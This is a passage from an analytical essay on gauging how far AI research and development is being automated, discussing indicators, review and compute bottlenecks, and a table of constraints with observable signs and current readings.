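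Each side can explain away the other's evidence. In 2025, models struggled to use a mouse and keyboard. Some might see this as a deep weakness, others as a fault in the software around the model that somebody would soon fix. One person sees rapid automation of coding as the start of an explosion, while another sees it as the quick removal of the easy tasks before progress stalls.

The evidence from 2026 fits more than one picture. The rise from under 1% to 26% fits an explosion, the queue for code review fits Amdahl's law, and the time that engineers now spend directing and checking agents fits the growth of new human work. Anthropic could test the last possibility by drawing a new sample of its tasks each year. If it keeps using its July 2026 list, the automated share could approach 100% while staff spend their time on tasks that aren't on the list.

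*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 indicators, several of which would help locate the bottleneck. Software could track how researchers divide their time between doing research and checking AI's work. Companies could record the number of defects found in AI-written code and analyses, grouped by how carefully someone had reviewed the work. They could also report how they divide their computing power among research activities, and what share of the research budget goes to compute.

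Each indicator can mislead on its own. Researchers might spend more time on review because review has become a bottleneck, or because managers have become more cautious. A falling headcount could indicate automation, but according to the paper, human work may become more valuable just before full automation, so companies might keep hiring until late in the process. A larger share of spending on compute could mean more AI researchers or just a bigger training run. Combinations of indicators are more informative. If staff spend more time on review and defects still increase, the agents are probably producing more than people can check.

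Most of these figures would take little effort to collect, but some are commercially sensitive, and *Measuring AI R&D Automation* suggests that companies could report them to governments in confidence. According to Toner and colleagues, participants who had worked in government cautioned that AI companies already share a good deal informally, and that strict legal duties might put the companies' lawyers in charge of what they disclose.

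The 14 indicators do not measure how long finished work waits. A laboratory could easily record this, because its software already logs when an agent submits a change, when a person approves it, when a researcher requests chips and when the experiment starts. If the wait for approval grew to three days while the wait for chips stayed at three hours, review would more likely be the constraint, and the laboratory could test this by hiring more reviewers for one team. The table therefore includes waiting times among the signs to look for.

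| Constraint | Observable sign | Present reading |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | More code brings more finished research | No longer the main limit at Anthropic, where Claude writes over 80% |
| Human review | Finished changes wait for approval; defects rise | A bottleneck for Anthropic's shared code; unclear for experiments |
| Research judgement | Experts reject competent work; people keep choosing the projects | Probably a limit: authors rejected both agent-run projects, but models are improving |
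| Compute for experiments | Approved experiments wait for chips | Probably tight; no published waiting times |
| Length of training runs | Improvements wait for the next large run | Runs take about three months or more; no direct measure of the delay they cause |
| Training data | Gains are largest where AI can check its own answers | Looser in programming than in biology; internet text may fall short after 2028 |
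| Coordination of agents | Extra agents add little, even with enough chips and review | Unknown, although Anthropic runs about 30,000 agents at once |
| Safety and security | Laboratories pause runs or delay releases | Binding for some OpenAI and Anthropic training in August, and for OpenAI's most capable models in late September |
| Strength of the whole loop | Progress keeps accelerating without more staff or chips | Not yet, according to Chan and colleagues, but getting closer |
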